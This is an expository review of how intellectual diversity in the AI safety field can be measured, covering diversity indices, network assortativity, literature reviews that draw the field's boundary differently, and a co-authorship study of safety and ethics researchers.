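# Empirical evidence on intellectual diversity in the AI safety field

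## The narrowness charge and how diversity can be measured

AI safety is research on preventing harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It became a distinct field in the mid-2010s, and much of its early work was on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) traces the worry about such harm to a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that machines might come to dominate people as they grew more efficient.

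AI ethics, a neighbouring field, studies fairness, accountability, transparency and the social effects of AI. Its two main conferences are FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) and AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society). The field grew quickly once deployed systems began to cause documented harm. In the early 2020s it had little contact with the AI safety field. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) compared the histories of the two fields and found that AI safety researchers organised their work around the danger of human extinction, while researchers on fair machine learning organised theirs around inequality. AI safety still had no independent conference at that point, and its researchers relied on workshops and panels at the large AI meetings.

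Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to do the most good with limited resources. Many of them accept longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. This leads them to care a great deal about existential risks, dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Effective altruists were early funders of AI safety and recruited many people into it. Researchers disagree about how much this early influence narrowed the field's thinking and whether the field has broadened since about 2020.

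### The charge and the replies

Critics trace the field's questions to a single lineage that runs from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence* (2014), and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky to the effective altruists who took up their arguments. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both treated artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks, as a possible threat to human survival. The critics say this premise determined which problems counted as important, and that people who did not share it stayed outside the field. Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk as foundational to the field. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a piece of journalism in Transformer, focuses more on institutions. It argues that researchers worried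 about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities, and may have given up some of academia's strengths in doing so.

The usual reply is that the field began narrow but has since broadened. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) traces the roots of AI safety to Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's framing and reports the criticism that ties to effective altruism made the field ideologically homogeneous. It then describes an expansion, partly in response to critics, into technical AI governance (the technical work needed to check and enforce rules on AI) and system safety (an engineering tradition that looks for the causes of accidents in whole systems, including the people who run them). It also reports a recent rise in experiments with human participants, for example on emotional reliance on chatbots, though it describes such work as still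 rare. Its evidence for the expansion is a handful of example papers, which show that the new kinds of work exist but not how much of the field they make up.

Another reply is that the field was never as narrow as the critics think. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed mostly peer-reviewed papers and found a great deal of work on ordinary engineering problems, such as models that fail on noisy data or on inputs that an attacker has designed to fool them. They see this work as a continuation of older safety engineering. This reply is in tension with the reply that the field has broadened. If robustness research always belonged to AI safety, the field started out broad and has broadened less, but if it did not, the review describes work in a neighbouring field. Much of the disagreement depends on how AI safety is defined, for example on whether it includes a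 paper on mislabelled training data whose authors have no interest in superintelligence.

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) argue in *A narrowing of AI research?* that narrowness is a risk for AI research in general. When nobody knows which approach will work, a community that has put everything into one approach has nothing to switch to if a hidden flaw turns up, and it has fewer ideas to recombine. The argument applies easily to AI safety, a field that studies hidden flaws, but it does not show that more diversity is always better. Rafols and Meyer (2009), in *Diversity and network coherence as indicators of interdisciplinarity*, knew of only anecdotes, and no systematic evidence, that more interdisciplinary research is better research. Philosophers of science have also pointed to drawbacks of diversity, including the work of communicating across disciplines and the risk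 that subgroups harden into opposing camps. Measuring diversity can therefore show whether the critics are right that the field is narrow, but not how much narrowness to tolerate.

### Four things "intellectual diversity" can mean

Intellectual diversity can refer to the disciplines in which researchers trained, the topics and methods of their work, their social ties, or their beliefs. Degrees and career histories show how researchers trained. The text of papers shows their topics and methods, and author lists show who works with whom. Measuring beliefs usually requires asking people.

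Rolin, Koskinen and colleagues (2023) draw related distinctions in *Social and cognitive diversity in science*. They use cognitive diversity to mean differences in disciplinary background, skills and problem-solving strategy, demographic diversity to mean differences such as gender, class and nationality, and social value diversity to mean differences in political and social values. They note that demographic diversity sometimes produces the other kinds, but not automatically. Likewise, diversity in one of the four senses used here does not automatically produce diversity in the others.

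Suppose a laboratory hires a philosopher, an anthropologist and an economist, and has all three write multiple-choice tests for language models. The laboratory is diverse in training but uniform in method. Conversely, a group of computer scientists with the same degree could use different methods, with some proving theorems and others interviewing hospital staff about a diagnostic tool.

Social ties can vary independently of both. Rafols and Meyer distinguish the diversity of a body of research from its coherence, or how closely its parts connect. They studied the reference lists of single articles in bionanoscience and found that an article could score high on one and low on the other, for instance by citing several disciplines that had not previously drawn on one another. The same would be true of a whole field if lawyers joined AI safety but kept writing only with other lawyers. The field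 would look broad in a count of disciplines, but a map of collaborations would show separate groups.

Beliefs are harder to infer from other characteristics. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts about how human-level AI might arrive and what could go wrong. Many held the views an outsider would expect, especially that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI. But McLean found more opposition to these views than anticipated, and the experts were split on many important questions. Seventeen interviews are too few to estimate how common each view is in the field, but they are a reason to be cautious about inferring people's beliefs from the people they associate with.

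These distinctions matter for the dispute because the two sides tend to talk about different things. The charge of "ideological homogeneity" is about beliefs, and the charge of "insularity" is largely about social ties. The reply that the field now includes governance and system safety is about topics. All of these claims could be true at once, so even a large study of paper topics would do little to confirm or refute the charge of shared ideology.

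### Variety, balance and disparity

Even within one of the four meanings, diversity has three parts. Variety is the number of kinds, balance is how evenly they are represented, and disparity is how different they are from one another. A rise in any one, with the others fixed, makes a field more diverse. Variety depends heavily on the classification used because, as *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* explains, it can never exceed the number of categories available. A questionnaire with three boxes for discipline can record at most three disciplines.

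The simplest way to combine variety and balance in one number is the Gini-Simpson index. Write $p_i$ for the share of researchers in discipline $i$. The index is one minus the sum of the squared shares:

$$1 - \sum_i p_i^2$$

This is the chance that two researchers, drawn at random with replacement, come from different disciplines. It is 0 when everyone comes from the same discipline. With $n$ disciplines, its maximum is $1 - 1/n$, or about 0.67 for three disciplines, which it reaches when all are equally common.

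The Gini-Simpson index does not account for how different disciplines are from one another. In one hypothetical field, 80% of researchers trained in computer science, 10% in mathematics and 10% in statistics. In another, 80% trained in computer science, 10% in philosophy and 10% in anthropology. Most people would call the second field more diverse, but both have an index of $1 - (0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 0.34$ because the shares are the same.

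The Rao-Stirling index adds that information. It needs a distance $d_{ij}$ between every two disciplines, from 0 for identical to 1 for entirely unlike, and it multiplies each distance by the shares of the two disciplines before adding up:

$$\sum_{i \neq j} d_{ij}\, p_i\, p_j$$

The sum includes each pair of different disciplines twice, once in each order, and equals the average distance between two researchers drawn at random. *Diversity and Interdisciplinarity* (Leydesdorff, 2018) uses this form. Counting each pair only once gives half the value.

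Suppose all distances in the technical field are 0.2. The index is then $2 \times 0.2 \times (0.08 + 0.08 + 0.01)$, or about 0.07. In the mixed field, suppose computer science is 0.8 from philosophy and 0.9 from anthropology, and philosophy and anthropology are 0.5 apart. The index is then $2 \times (0.8 \times 0.08 + 0.9 \times 0.08 + 0.5 \times 0.01)$, or about 0.28. This is roughly four times the technical field's score, and the difference comes entirely from the distances.

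The result therefore depends on where the distances come from, and the ones used here are made up. Porter and Rafols (2009), in *Is science becoming more interdisciplinary?*, derived theirs from citations. They took 30,261 articles, sorted the journals that these articles cited into 244 subject categories, and treated two categories as similar when the same articles tended to cite both. This method gives some protection against relabelling. In Rafols and Meyer's figures, "nanoscience and nanotechnology" is only about 0.04 from general materials science, so adding it as a new category barely changes the index. A new name for old alignment work would barely change it either, provided the distances are sound. But scores based on different sets of distances are not comparable. Most of Porter and Rafols's averages for 2005 were between 0.53 and 0.66. When they repeated the calculation for the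 same articles with a second set of distances, most scores were between 0.35 and 0.45.

Leydesdorff's more basic objection is that diversity has three parts but the Rao-Stirling formula uses only shares and distances, so the shares combine variety and balance. The simpler Gini-Simpson index has the same problem. A field split evenly between two disciplines scores 0.50, while a field with ten disciplines scores 0.43 if one has 75% of the researchers and the other nine divide the rest equally. Someone who cares about variety would rank the second field higher.

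Leydesdorff tested the point on the patents of twenty cities in 2016. Boston and Rotterdam tie at 0.80 on Rao-Stirling diversity, but Boston scores more than three times as high as Rotterdam on a replacement index that multiplies separate terms for the three parts. However, the replacement index measures balance with the Gini coefficient, which is zero when all shares are equal and rises as they become more unequal, so a perfectly even portfolio would score zero under the printed formula. It is probably safer to report the number of disciplines, their shares and the distances between them separately, alongside any combined index.

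By these definitions, example papers in governance or system safety are evidence of variety, but the critics mostly complain about a lack of balance. They can accept that other approaches exist and still argue that one approach gets most of the people, money and attention. Testing that claim requires measuring each approach's share of all three.

### Homophily, null models and assortativity

Studies of social ties usually start with a co-authorship network, a graph in which each researcher is a point and a shared paper links two researchers. Homophily is the share of links that join members of the same group. If eight out of ten links in a network of safety and ethics researchers join two safety researchers or two ethics researchers, homophily is 80%.

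That number means little without an estimate of what chance would produce. If 95% of the researchers in a network belong to one group, almost every link will fall inside a group whatever anyone's preferences are. Analysts therefore generate many randomised versions of the network, called null models, and check how often the measure comes out as high as it did in the real one. Roytburg and Miller apply two common kinds to safety and ethics authors in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. A label shuffle keeps every link in place and randomly shuffles the group labels among the researchers. Degree-preserving rewiring keeps the labels in place and randomly moves the links, with each researcher keeping the same number of them.

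The assortativity coefficient builds the comparison with chance into a single number. Newman, in *Mixing patterns in networks*, defines it as

$$r = \frac{\text{observed within-group share} - \text{expected share}}{1 - \text{expected share}}$$

The share of within-group links expected by chance is calculated from link ends. Each link has two ends, one at each author, so an author with fifty co-authors accounts for fifty ends and counts for more than an author with only a few. When links have no direction, as in co-authorship, the expected share is the sum of the squares of each group's share of the ends. The coefficient is 1 when every link stays within a group, 0 when within-group links are as common as expected by chance, and negative when they are less common than that.

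Suppose again that homophily is 80%. If the two groups each have half of the link ends, the expected share is $0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50$, and $r$ is $0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60$. If one group has 80% of the ends and the other 20%, the expected share is $0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68$, and $r$ is $0.12 / 0.32$, or about 0.38. Segregation is much weaker in the second case, although homophily is the same. If one group in a field is growing quickly, homophily can therefore rise or fall with no change in how people choose their co-authors.

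Newman calculates $r$ for sexual partnerships by race, using data from a 1992 study in San Francisco. About 74% of partnerships were within one of four groups, against roughly 31% expected by chance, which gives a coefficient of 0.621. Newman also shows how to estimate the error in $r$ by removing one link at a time and recomputing. For San Francisco the error is 0.014, so a drop from 0.62 to 0.61 in a second survey of the same size could easily be due to chance.

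Researchers mostly write with people who share their laboratory, supervisor or grant, so almost any two specialities with separate laboratories will have a coefficient well above zero. It would therefore be a mistake to infer hostility or ideology from a high coefficient alone.

### What a test of growing pluralism needs

To test whether AI safety has become more pluralistic, a study needs a fixed boundary for what counts as AI safety, a stated measure of diversity, data from at least two dates and another field for comparison.

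Measuring diversity in AI safety requires first deciding what counts as AI safety, and the field's own members disagree about that. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine the natural proposal that a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, and argue that this conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations think and talk. Policy definitions vary too. Wang contrasts the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which includes discrimination and bias under safety, with SB 1047, a California bill aimed at mass casualties and severe financial damage. Suppose a reviewer counts 100 alignment papers in 2020 and, using a wider definition in 2025, counts 100 alignment papers and 50 on fairness. With alignment and fairness treated as two topics, the Gini-Simpson diversity index rises from 0 to 0.44. If researchers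 were writing 50 fairness papers a year all along, the whole increase comes from the wider definition.

The choice of measure can matter as much. Porter and Rafols's study of six research fields from 1975 to 2005 is a good model for measuring diversity. The number of disciplines that an average article cited rose by about 50%, and the number of authors per article by about 75%. Rao-Stirling diversity rose much less, mostly by around 5%, because the newly cited disciplines took small shares of the references and tended to be close neighbours of the citing field. Someone could quote the first two figures as evidence of a transformation, or the last as evidence of little change. Stating the measure before looking at the results prevents researchers from picking whichever figure suits their argument.

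Showing that a field's diversity has grown requires measurements from at least two dates, and preferably more. In Porter and Rafols's neuroscience sample, the index was 0.620 in 1975, 0.608 in 1995 and 0.637 in 2005, so the first two readings alone would have suggested a decline. Network measures can also be tracked over time. *Collaboration in sensor network research* (2009) reports the assortativity coefficient for each year from 2001 to 2007, by university, department, academic position and country of origin. A single snapshot of AI safety can show that the field is broad or narrow on some measure, but not whether it is becoming more or less so.

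Without a comparison field, changes happening across research could be mistaken for changes specific to AI safety. Author lists grew longer in all six fields that Porter and Rafols studied, for example, so longer author lists in safety papers would not distinguish the field. AI research as a whole is the obvious benchmark. Klinger and colleagues measured the spread of topics in AI preprints up to August 2020, using three families of index, each in three versions. They found that thematic diversity had stagnated even as the number of papers grew rapidly, with 60% of the AI papers in the collection dating from after 2018. If AI safety broadened over a period when AI research did not, that would suggest a change specific to safety. If both moved together, the explanation probably lies in AI research at large rather than in the influence of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and effective altruism.

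## Four reviews that draw the field's boundary differently

Reviewers have used keyword searches, a hand-built list, each paper's stated motivation, and a trained classifier to decide which papers count as AI safety research. The resulting descriptions of the field differ greatly.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini explain that the field's boundary affects what researchers read, whom they write with and which experts are heard in politics. They describe three ways to draw it. The Safety Conception defines the field by the aim of reducing harm, so it includes work on bias and privacy. The Catastrophic Conception defines it as dealing only or mainly with catastrophes that future systems might cause. The Engineering Conception treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering that uses its methods, so it excludes a philosophical argument about superintelligence, even if the author is worried about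 harm.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend the Safety Conception. Many researchers would probably accept it if asked, but in practice they use "AI safety" more narrowly. Reviewers will therefore collect different papers depending on whether they follow researchers' stated definition or their usage.

### Keyword searches in the scholarly databases

In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) counted papers published between 1985 and 2019. They divided AI safety into technical safety, AI ethics and AI policy, and wrote thirteen search queries for topics within these areas. They tuned the queries on Scopus, a large database of academic publications, until about 90% of the results they sampled were relevant. Then they ran them on Web of Science, a similar database, and Google Scholar.

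Juric and colleagues call the 90% figure purity. It limits the share of irrelevant papers but doesn't measure how many relevant ones the search missed. A query that returns 90 relevant papers and 10 irrelevant ones has a purity of 90% whether the literature contains 95 relevant papers or 9,000. They left out verifiability, roughly whether people can check that a system meets its requirements, because they could not find a query with high enough purity. A topic with its own jargon, such as "reward hacking" (when a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend), is much easier to search for than one that researchers describe in everyday words.

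The journal counts suggest that engineering dominates the field. *Expert Systems with Applications* led the technical journals with 249 papers, ahead of *IEEE Access* with 237 and *Neurocomputing* with 200. The leading ethics journals, *AI and Society* and *Ethics and Information Technology*, had 32 each. Juric and colleagues did not rank policy journals because there were so few policy papers.

The ratio of 249 to 32 does not measure the balance between the AI safety and AI ethics communities. Juric and colleagues classed fairness as part of technical safety, and their query for AI ethics included "friendly AI", a term associated with Yudkowsky, as well as any paper that combined "superintelligence" with "risk" or "existential risk" with "AI". A paper in Bostrom's tradition would therefore count as ethics, while a paper on bias in lending algorithms would count as technical safety, provided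 it used the word "ethics" somewhere. Most people in either community would sort these papers in nearly the opposite way.

The technical part of the corpus is also broad. The interpretability query required only "interpretable" or "interpretability" together with "artificial intelligence", so a paper on an interpretable model for forecasting electricity demand could qualify even if its author had no interest in safety. Among the most common keywords in the corpus were decision trees (1,017 papers), fuzzy systems (929) and genetic algorithms (738), which are general-purpose techniques. Much of the corpus is probably applied machine learning papers that mention interpretability as a selling point. Juric and colleagues found that interpretability contributed more to the field's growth than any other topic, which may be partly because this query was so broad.

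Their own priorities were rather different from the emphasis of their corpus. They called value alignment the most important subfield in the long term. They also warned that much interesting work appeared only as preprints or in blogs and blog comments, and that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, had decided not to publish most of its research. A search of academic databases was therefore especially likely to miss the people whom critics describe as dominating AI safety.

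### A hand-built list that includes forum posts

Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Researching Alignment Research*, covered sources that database searches leave out. They analysed 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers publish and discuss their work, and 707 papers from the preprint server arXiv. For the papers, they started from an existing bibliography on the safety of transformative AI (systems that could change society on the scale of the industrial revolution) and added others from similar lists or on their own judgement. They were deliberately strict, to keep irrelevant papers to a minimum. A later study of 200 widely read safety papers also relied on selection by hand.

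Kirchner and colleagues then let an algorithm sort the corpus. A language model called SPECTER turned the title and abstract of each item into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects received similar vectors. A method called k-means divided the items into $k$ clusters. It starts with $k$ points as provisional centres, assigns each item to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats these steps until the assignments settle. The aim is to make the total squared distance between items and their centres as small as possible:

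$$\sum_{c=1}^{k} \sum_{x \in C_c} \lVert x - \mu_c \rVert^2$$

Here $C_c$ is the set of items in cluster $c$, and $\mu_c$ is its centre. More clusters always allow a smaller total, so the analyst has to decide when to stop. Kirchner and colleagues plotted the total against $k$ and chose five clusters, where the curve bends and adding more reduces the total only slightly.

They chose the cluster names after skimming the articles and looking at who wrote the most in each cluster. "Agent alignment" is about systems that act in an environment, usually trained by trial and error with rewards. "Tool alignment" is about systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models. "Alignment foundations" covers the field's basic concepts, "value alignment" covers learning human preferences, and "AI governance" covers the politics, economics and ethics of the transition to advanced AI.

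K-means returns as many clusters as the analyst requests, so the five clusters are not evidence that alignment research has five natural parts. The subjects they cover are more informative. Four of the five labels describe kinds of alignment research, and none describes work on fairness, privacy or noisy data. This is unsurprising because the starting bibliography was about transformative AI, so the absence of a fairness cluster does not show that safety researchers ignore fairness.

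The comparison between clusters better supports the charge of insularity. Alignment foundations contained most of the field's seminal work, appeared mostly on the forum and had few connections to the applied clusters. It also had the most unequal distribution of articles among authors. Kirchner and colleagues concluded that a fairly small number of people were driving this research and that it was poorly integrated with the rest. But part of the separation could be an artefact, because they note that forum posts and papers have different formats, which can affect the vectors.

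An error in the first version of the corpus shows that the way papers are collected can strongly affect the results. The number of alignment papers on arXiv appeared to have fallen in recent years. This surprised Kirchner and colleagues, who suspected that they had missed recent work. They trained a classifier to distinguish alignment papers from the papers that alignment papers cite, applied it to the AI section of arXiv, and added every paper that scored above 75%. With these additions, the apparent decline became a rapid increase. The five clusters still occupied distinct regions of the map, but the new papers filled some of the gap between alignment foundations and agent alignment, which made the field look less divided.

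### Screening papers by their stated motivation

People who argue that the field is broad can cite the review by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh. The two searched Web of Science and Scopus for papers that combined a term such as "machine learning" with any word matching safe\*, robust\* or align\*, where the asterisk stands for any ending. They added further terms, such as "model" or "data", to limit the results to papers connected to a stage in the life of an AI system. They finished the search on 1 November 2023, so the review includes nothing from the three years since.

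The databases returned 2,666 papers. Another 117 came from snowball sampling, which here meant following citations outwards from 11 influential papers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh screened titles and abstracts, and then full texts. They removed papers that were not mainly about AI, papers whose stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe AI, and papers too specific to one application to offer wider lessons. This left 383 papers, about one in seven.

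Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh excluded the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, a forum closely associated with Yudkowsky that supplied three quarters of Kirchner and colleagues' items. Preprints could enter the review only through the snowball sample. They acknowledge that a truly comprehensive analysis would have to cover the forums.

They mapped which terms occurred together in titles and abstracts and found four clusters. The largest was about people and society, including terms related to trust, accountability and safety assurance. The other three were about safe reinforcement learning (training agents by reward without letting them take dangerous actions), supervised learning (training on labelled examples) and adversarial attacks. The clusters group words rather than papers, so their sizes do not show how many researchers work on each subject.

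Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also sorted the papers into eight types of risk. "Noise and outliers" was the most common, followed by a lack of monitoring and misspecified systems. The least common was "undesirable behaviour", which includes work on corrigibility (whether an AI system allows people to correct it) and on containing a superintelligence. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025) adds that a very small fraction of the papers dealt explicitly with extinction, and that roughly two thirds proposed or tested concrete ways to reduce a risk.

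From these results they argue that AI safety should be understood to include research with many motives and methods. They worry that equating the field with existential risk will exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons and mislead the public. They add that it could lead people who doubt the predictions of catastrophe to resist safety measures in general. Kasirzadeh also argues that legislators can agree on rules for failures they can observe without first agreeing on whether superintelligence is likely.

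Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that fixes to current systems will not scale to superintelligence, and replies that safety engineering has always been incremental. Early aircraft inspections, for example, developed into today's strict airworthiness rules over decades of learning from failures. The analogy does not fully answer the objection, because aviation survived its crashes and engineers could learn from them, while people who fear superintelligence generally think that the first serious failure could be the last.

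Another objection is that the search terms bring in work by engineers who may never have called it AI safety. One of the papers is a 2020 article by Cappozzo, Greselin and Murphy, in a data analysis journal, about statistical classification when the data contain outliers and wrong labels. At least three others are about "safe semi-supervised learning", where "safe" means roughly that adding unlabelled examples should not make a classifier worse. In statistics, "robust" ordinarily describes a method that tolerates outliers, so noise and outliers may be prominent in the results partly because robust\* was a search term.

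The screening partly answers this objection, since each paper was supposed to state a need for safe AI. More importantly, the review includes these engineers on purpose. Kasirzadeh argues that a narrow focus on extinction sidelines the safety and systems engineers who are already repairing today's brittle systems, and that a broader definition would properly recognize their expertise.

This is a reasonable argument about how people ought to define AI safety, but it does less to answer the charge that the field is narrow. The critics are mostly concerned with a particular community that has its own funders, forums and research priorities, and research on outliers by statisticians is not evidence that this community listens to them. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh have since expanded the 383 papers into a corpus of 3,550 that also covers AI ethics.

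### A trained classifier and its country shares

The largest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. ETO defines AI safety research as work on making AI systems perform their intended functions in real-world conditions with minimal adverse side effects. The definition includes robustness, explainability, alignment, unwanted bias and monitoring. It usually excludes moral theory, research agendas and studies of the field itself, and research on public policy is less likely to qualify. Read strictly, the definition could exclude *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that, according to Harding and Kirk-Giannini, helped set the field's early technical agenda. ETO says the definition is deliberately broad and warns that people with a more specific idea of AI safety may have different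 research in mind.

ETO staff applied the definition to 2,806 articles, reading each title and abstract and marking the article as AI safety or not. Other researchers at the center independently marked 256 of them. Even with a detailed written definition, the two judgements agreed only 75% of the time, according to ETO's *Documentation* of its article database.

ETO then used these judgements to train a classifier. In a test, staff had also marked 73.1% of the articles that the classifier marked as AI safety, and the classifier found 79.8% of all the articles that staff had marked. At these rates, for every 1,000 articles the classifier marks, about 269 are wrong and another 185 that belong are missing. These errors largely cancel in the total, which is only about 9% too high (1,000 instead of roughly 916), but they make the list of articles less reliable than the count. The error rates may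 also be different in the full database, since ETO drew the test articles from a pool that it had chosen as potentially related to safety.

ETO has published shares of AI safety articles by country or region for three overlapping periods. *The state of global AI safety research* covered about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022, of which 40% had American authors, 12% had Chinese authors and 19% had European authors. The following year, *Still a drop in the bucket* covered about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, and the shares were 30% American, 12% Chinese and 18% European. ETO's newest table, for 2019 to 2024, puts the United States at 21%, China at 12%, Germany at 5%, and the United Kingdom and India at 4% each.

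The fall in the American share is weak evidence that AI safety is rapidly becoming less American, because ETO's data or methods have almost certainly changed between releases. The earlier figures, a 30% American share of 45,000 articles, imply about 13,500 American articles for 2018 to 2023. The newest table gives only 11,829 for 2019 to 2024. Dropping 2018 and adding 2024 should have raised the total, since the same table shows American output growing by 66% between 2019 and 2024. Some of the fall in the American share therefore probably comes from the change in ETO's data or methods.

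The shares have other weaknesses. ETO's *Documentation* for its Research Almanac explains that articles with no recorded affiliation count toward the overall total but not toward any country's, which lowers every country's share. ETO also counts only articles with an English title or abstract, which probably leaves out a good deal of Chinese research. And the shares are based on where authors work, not where they come from, so a Texan professor who moves to Tokyo adds to Japan's total from then on.

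ETO's tables on AI safety list countries, organisations and companies but not disciplines, so they don't show directly whether philosophers or anthropologists have joined the field. The underlying database does assign disciplines to articles. A model compares each article's text with Wikipedia articles on 19 disciplines, and ETO keeps the three best matches. These labels describe an article's subject, so they don't show which disciplines its authors trained in.

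The three-label rule would also distort a diversity index. If every safety article received the same three labels, say computer science, mathematics and engineering, the Gini-Simpson index would reach its three-discipline maximum of about 0.67, even though the articles did not differ in discipline. To avoid this, an analyst would need to use the strength of each match, or only the best match.

### One paper on noisy labels

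A hypothetical paper shows how the reviews differ. In 2018, two engineers publish "Robust supervised learning with noisy labels" in a peer-reviewed journal. They mislabel a tenth of the images in a training set, propose a machine learning method that loses little accuracy from these errors, and mention in the introduction that hospitals need safe AI systems.

Juric and colleagues would probably miss the paper, because their query for robustness was "adversarial examples" and the engineers are dealing with accidental errors, not attacks. Google Scholar could still return it, since it searches full texts, if the paper's reference list included an article with "adversarial examples" in its title. Kirchner and colleagues would almost certainly leave it out, because it is not about alignment and they were strict about what they added by hand.

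Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's search would find the paper through "robust" and "machine learning", and the remark about hospitals would probably get it past the screening, much as happened with the article by Cappozzo, Greselin and Murphy. ETO would probably include it too, since its definition covers noise and corruption in input data. However, the classifier might miss it, and ETO is less inclined to count papers that rely on benchmark scores to make their case. If the engineers had cut the remark about hospitals and changed nothing else, the paper would fail Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's test of motivation but could still meet ETO's definition.

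## Co-authorship between safety and ethics researchers at twelve conferences

Reviews of what safety researchers write about can't show who their co-authors are. Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship between safety and ethics researchers directly, using papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They released the study as a preprint in December 2025, and it appeared in July 2026 in the proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which tries to bring the two fields together.

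Roytburg and Miller conclude that a schism divides safety from ethics and that cross-field collaboration depends on a handful of people. Their data support a partial separation, but the evidence that the connections between the fields are unusually fragile is much weaker.

### From 102,329 papers to 4,564 authors

Four of the twelve conferences cover AI in general (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI), and five cover natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. The other three are FAccT, AIES and SaTML, a small conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. The twelve conferences published 102,329 papers in total, not counting NeurIPS and ICML in 2025, whose proceedings were not yet in the official records.

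Roytburg and Miller first searched these papers for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords drawn from surveys of each field. Some keywords are distinctive, such as "corrigibility" for safety and "predictive policing" for ethics. Others are very general, such as "testing" and "validation" for safety and "transparency" and "copyright" for ethics. In a trial on 225 papers they had sorted by hand, the safety keywords matched 91% of the safety papers and the ethics keywords matched 80% of the ethics papers. But 41% of the non-safety papers also matched a safety keyword, and 56% of the non-ethics papers matched an ethics keyword.

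To remove the false matches, they had a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the title and abstract of each matching paper and decide whether its main topic was safety or ethics. The instructions defined safety as the technical work of making advanced AI systems robust and reliable, and ethics as the study of AI's social, moral and philosophical implications. Of the about 11,800 papers that had matched a keyword, 6,442 passed this filter, with 20,690 authors among them.

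Two people then checked 120 of the model's decisions. One agreed with the model on 109 and the other on 113, and they agreed with each other on 111. Roytburg and Miller report the agreement between the two people as a Cohen's kappa of 0.925. Kappa discounts the agreement expected by chance, but 111 divided by 120 is exactly 0.925, so the figure appears to be the plain share of agreements. If each person had accepted half of the papers, the true kappa would be 0.85, which is still high. The model therefore seems to have been good at deciding which papers belonged in the corpus, at least for the three large conferences in the check, which did not include FAccT or AIES.

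About 92% of the papers at FAccT and AIES passed both filters, compared with 4% of those at natural language processing conferences. FAccT and AIES supplied 21% of the final corpus, and SaTML supplied less than 2%. Ethics researchers had two conferences of their own in the sample, while safety researchers had at most one, SaTML, which is small and focuses on security. Some of the separation between the fields could therefore come from researchers attending different conferences. Roytburg and Miller list separate conferences among the causes of the divide.

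The language model decided whether a paper stayed in the corpus, but the keywords decided which field it belonged to. Roytburg and Miller gave each paper a score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{safety keyword matches}}{\text{safety keyword matches} + \text{ethics keyword matches}}$$

A paper that scores 1 is "pure safety", one that scores 0 is "pure ethics", and anything in between is "mixed". An abstract that mentions "reward hacking" and "jailbreaking" scores 1. If it also mentions "misinformation", the score drops to about 0.67 and the paper becomes mixed. The corpus has 2,874 pure safety papers (44.6%), 2,959 pure ethics papers (45.9%) and 609 mixed papers (9.5%).

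They classified each author by applying the same rule to the combined scores of all the author's papers. They dropped everyone with only one paper in the corpus, because the network was otherwise too sparse to analyse. This left 4,564 authors, or 22% of the total. Of these, 1,233 were pure safety, 1,003 were pure ethics and 2,328 (51%) were mixed.

Half of the repeat authors were mixed, meaning that they had used vocabulary from both fields, which is some evidence against a schism. However, the rule makes authors less likely to count as pure the more papers they write. If each of a safety specialist's papers has a 10% chance of containing an ethics keyword, the specialist has an 81% chance of still being pure after two papers, but only a 35% chance after ten. Among authors with a single paper, who take that paper's label, about 9% were mixed.

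The keyword lists also affect what counts as safety, because "AI governance" and "AI regulation" are on the ethics list. A paper on regulating dangerous AI would be classed as mixed if it used the phrase "existential risk", or possibly as pure ethics if it used no safety keyword, even if its author worked at an AI safety organisation. The expansion into governance that Bo and colleagues describe would therefore not appear in this data as a broadening of AI safety.

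Roytburg and Miller left out preprints that had not appeared at a conference. They argue that preprints have not passed peer review, that many would duplicate conference papers, and that finding all the relevant ones would require searching through networks of authors, which would distort a study of those networks. They acknowledge that their corpus also leaves out journals and company reports. It contains no forum posts, so it covers little of the work of the community that critics describe as descended from Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Many of the pure safety authors are probably machine learning researchers who study robustness or jailbreaks and have no connection to effective altruism.

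### How much collaboration stays within each field

In Roytburg and Miller's co-authorship network, 83.1% of links joined two researchers from the same group, a measure called homophily. The share was 73.5% for links involving safety researchers and 68.2% for those involving ethics researchers. In a second network, which linked papers that shared an author, homophily was 71.2% overall, 46.5% for safety and 61.6% for ethics.

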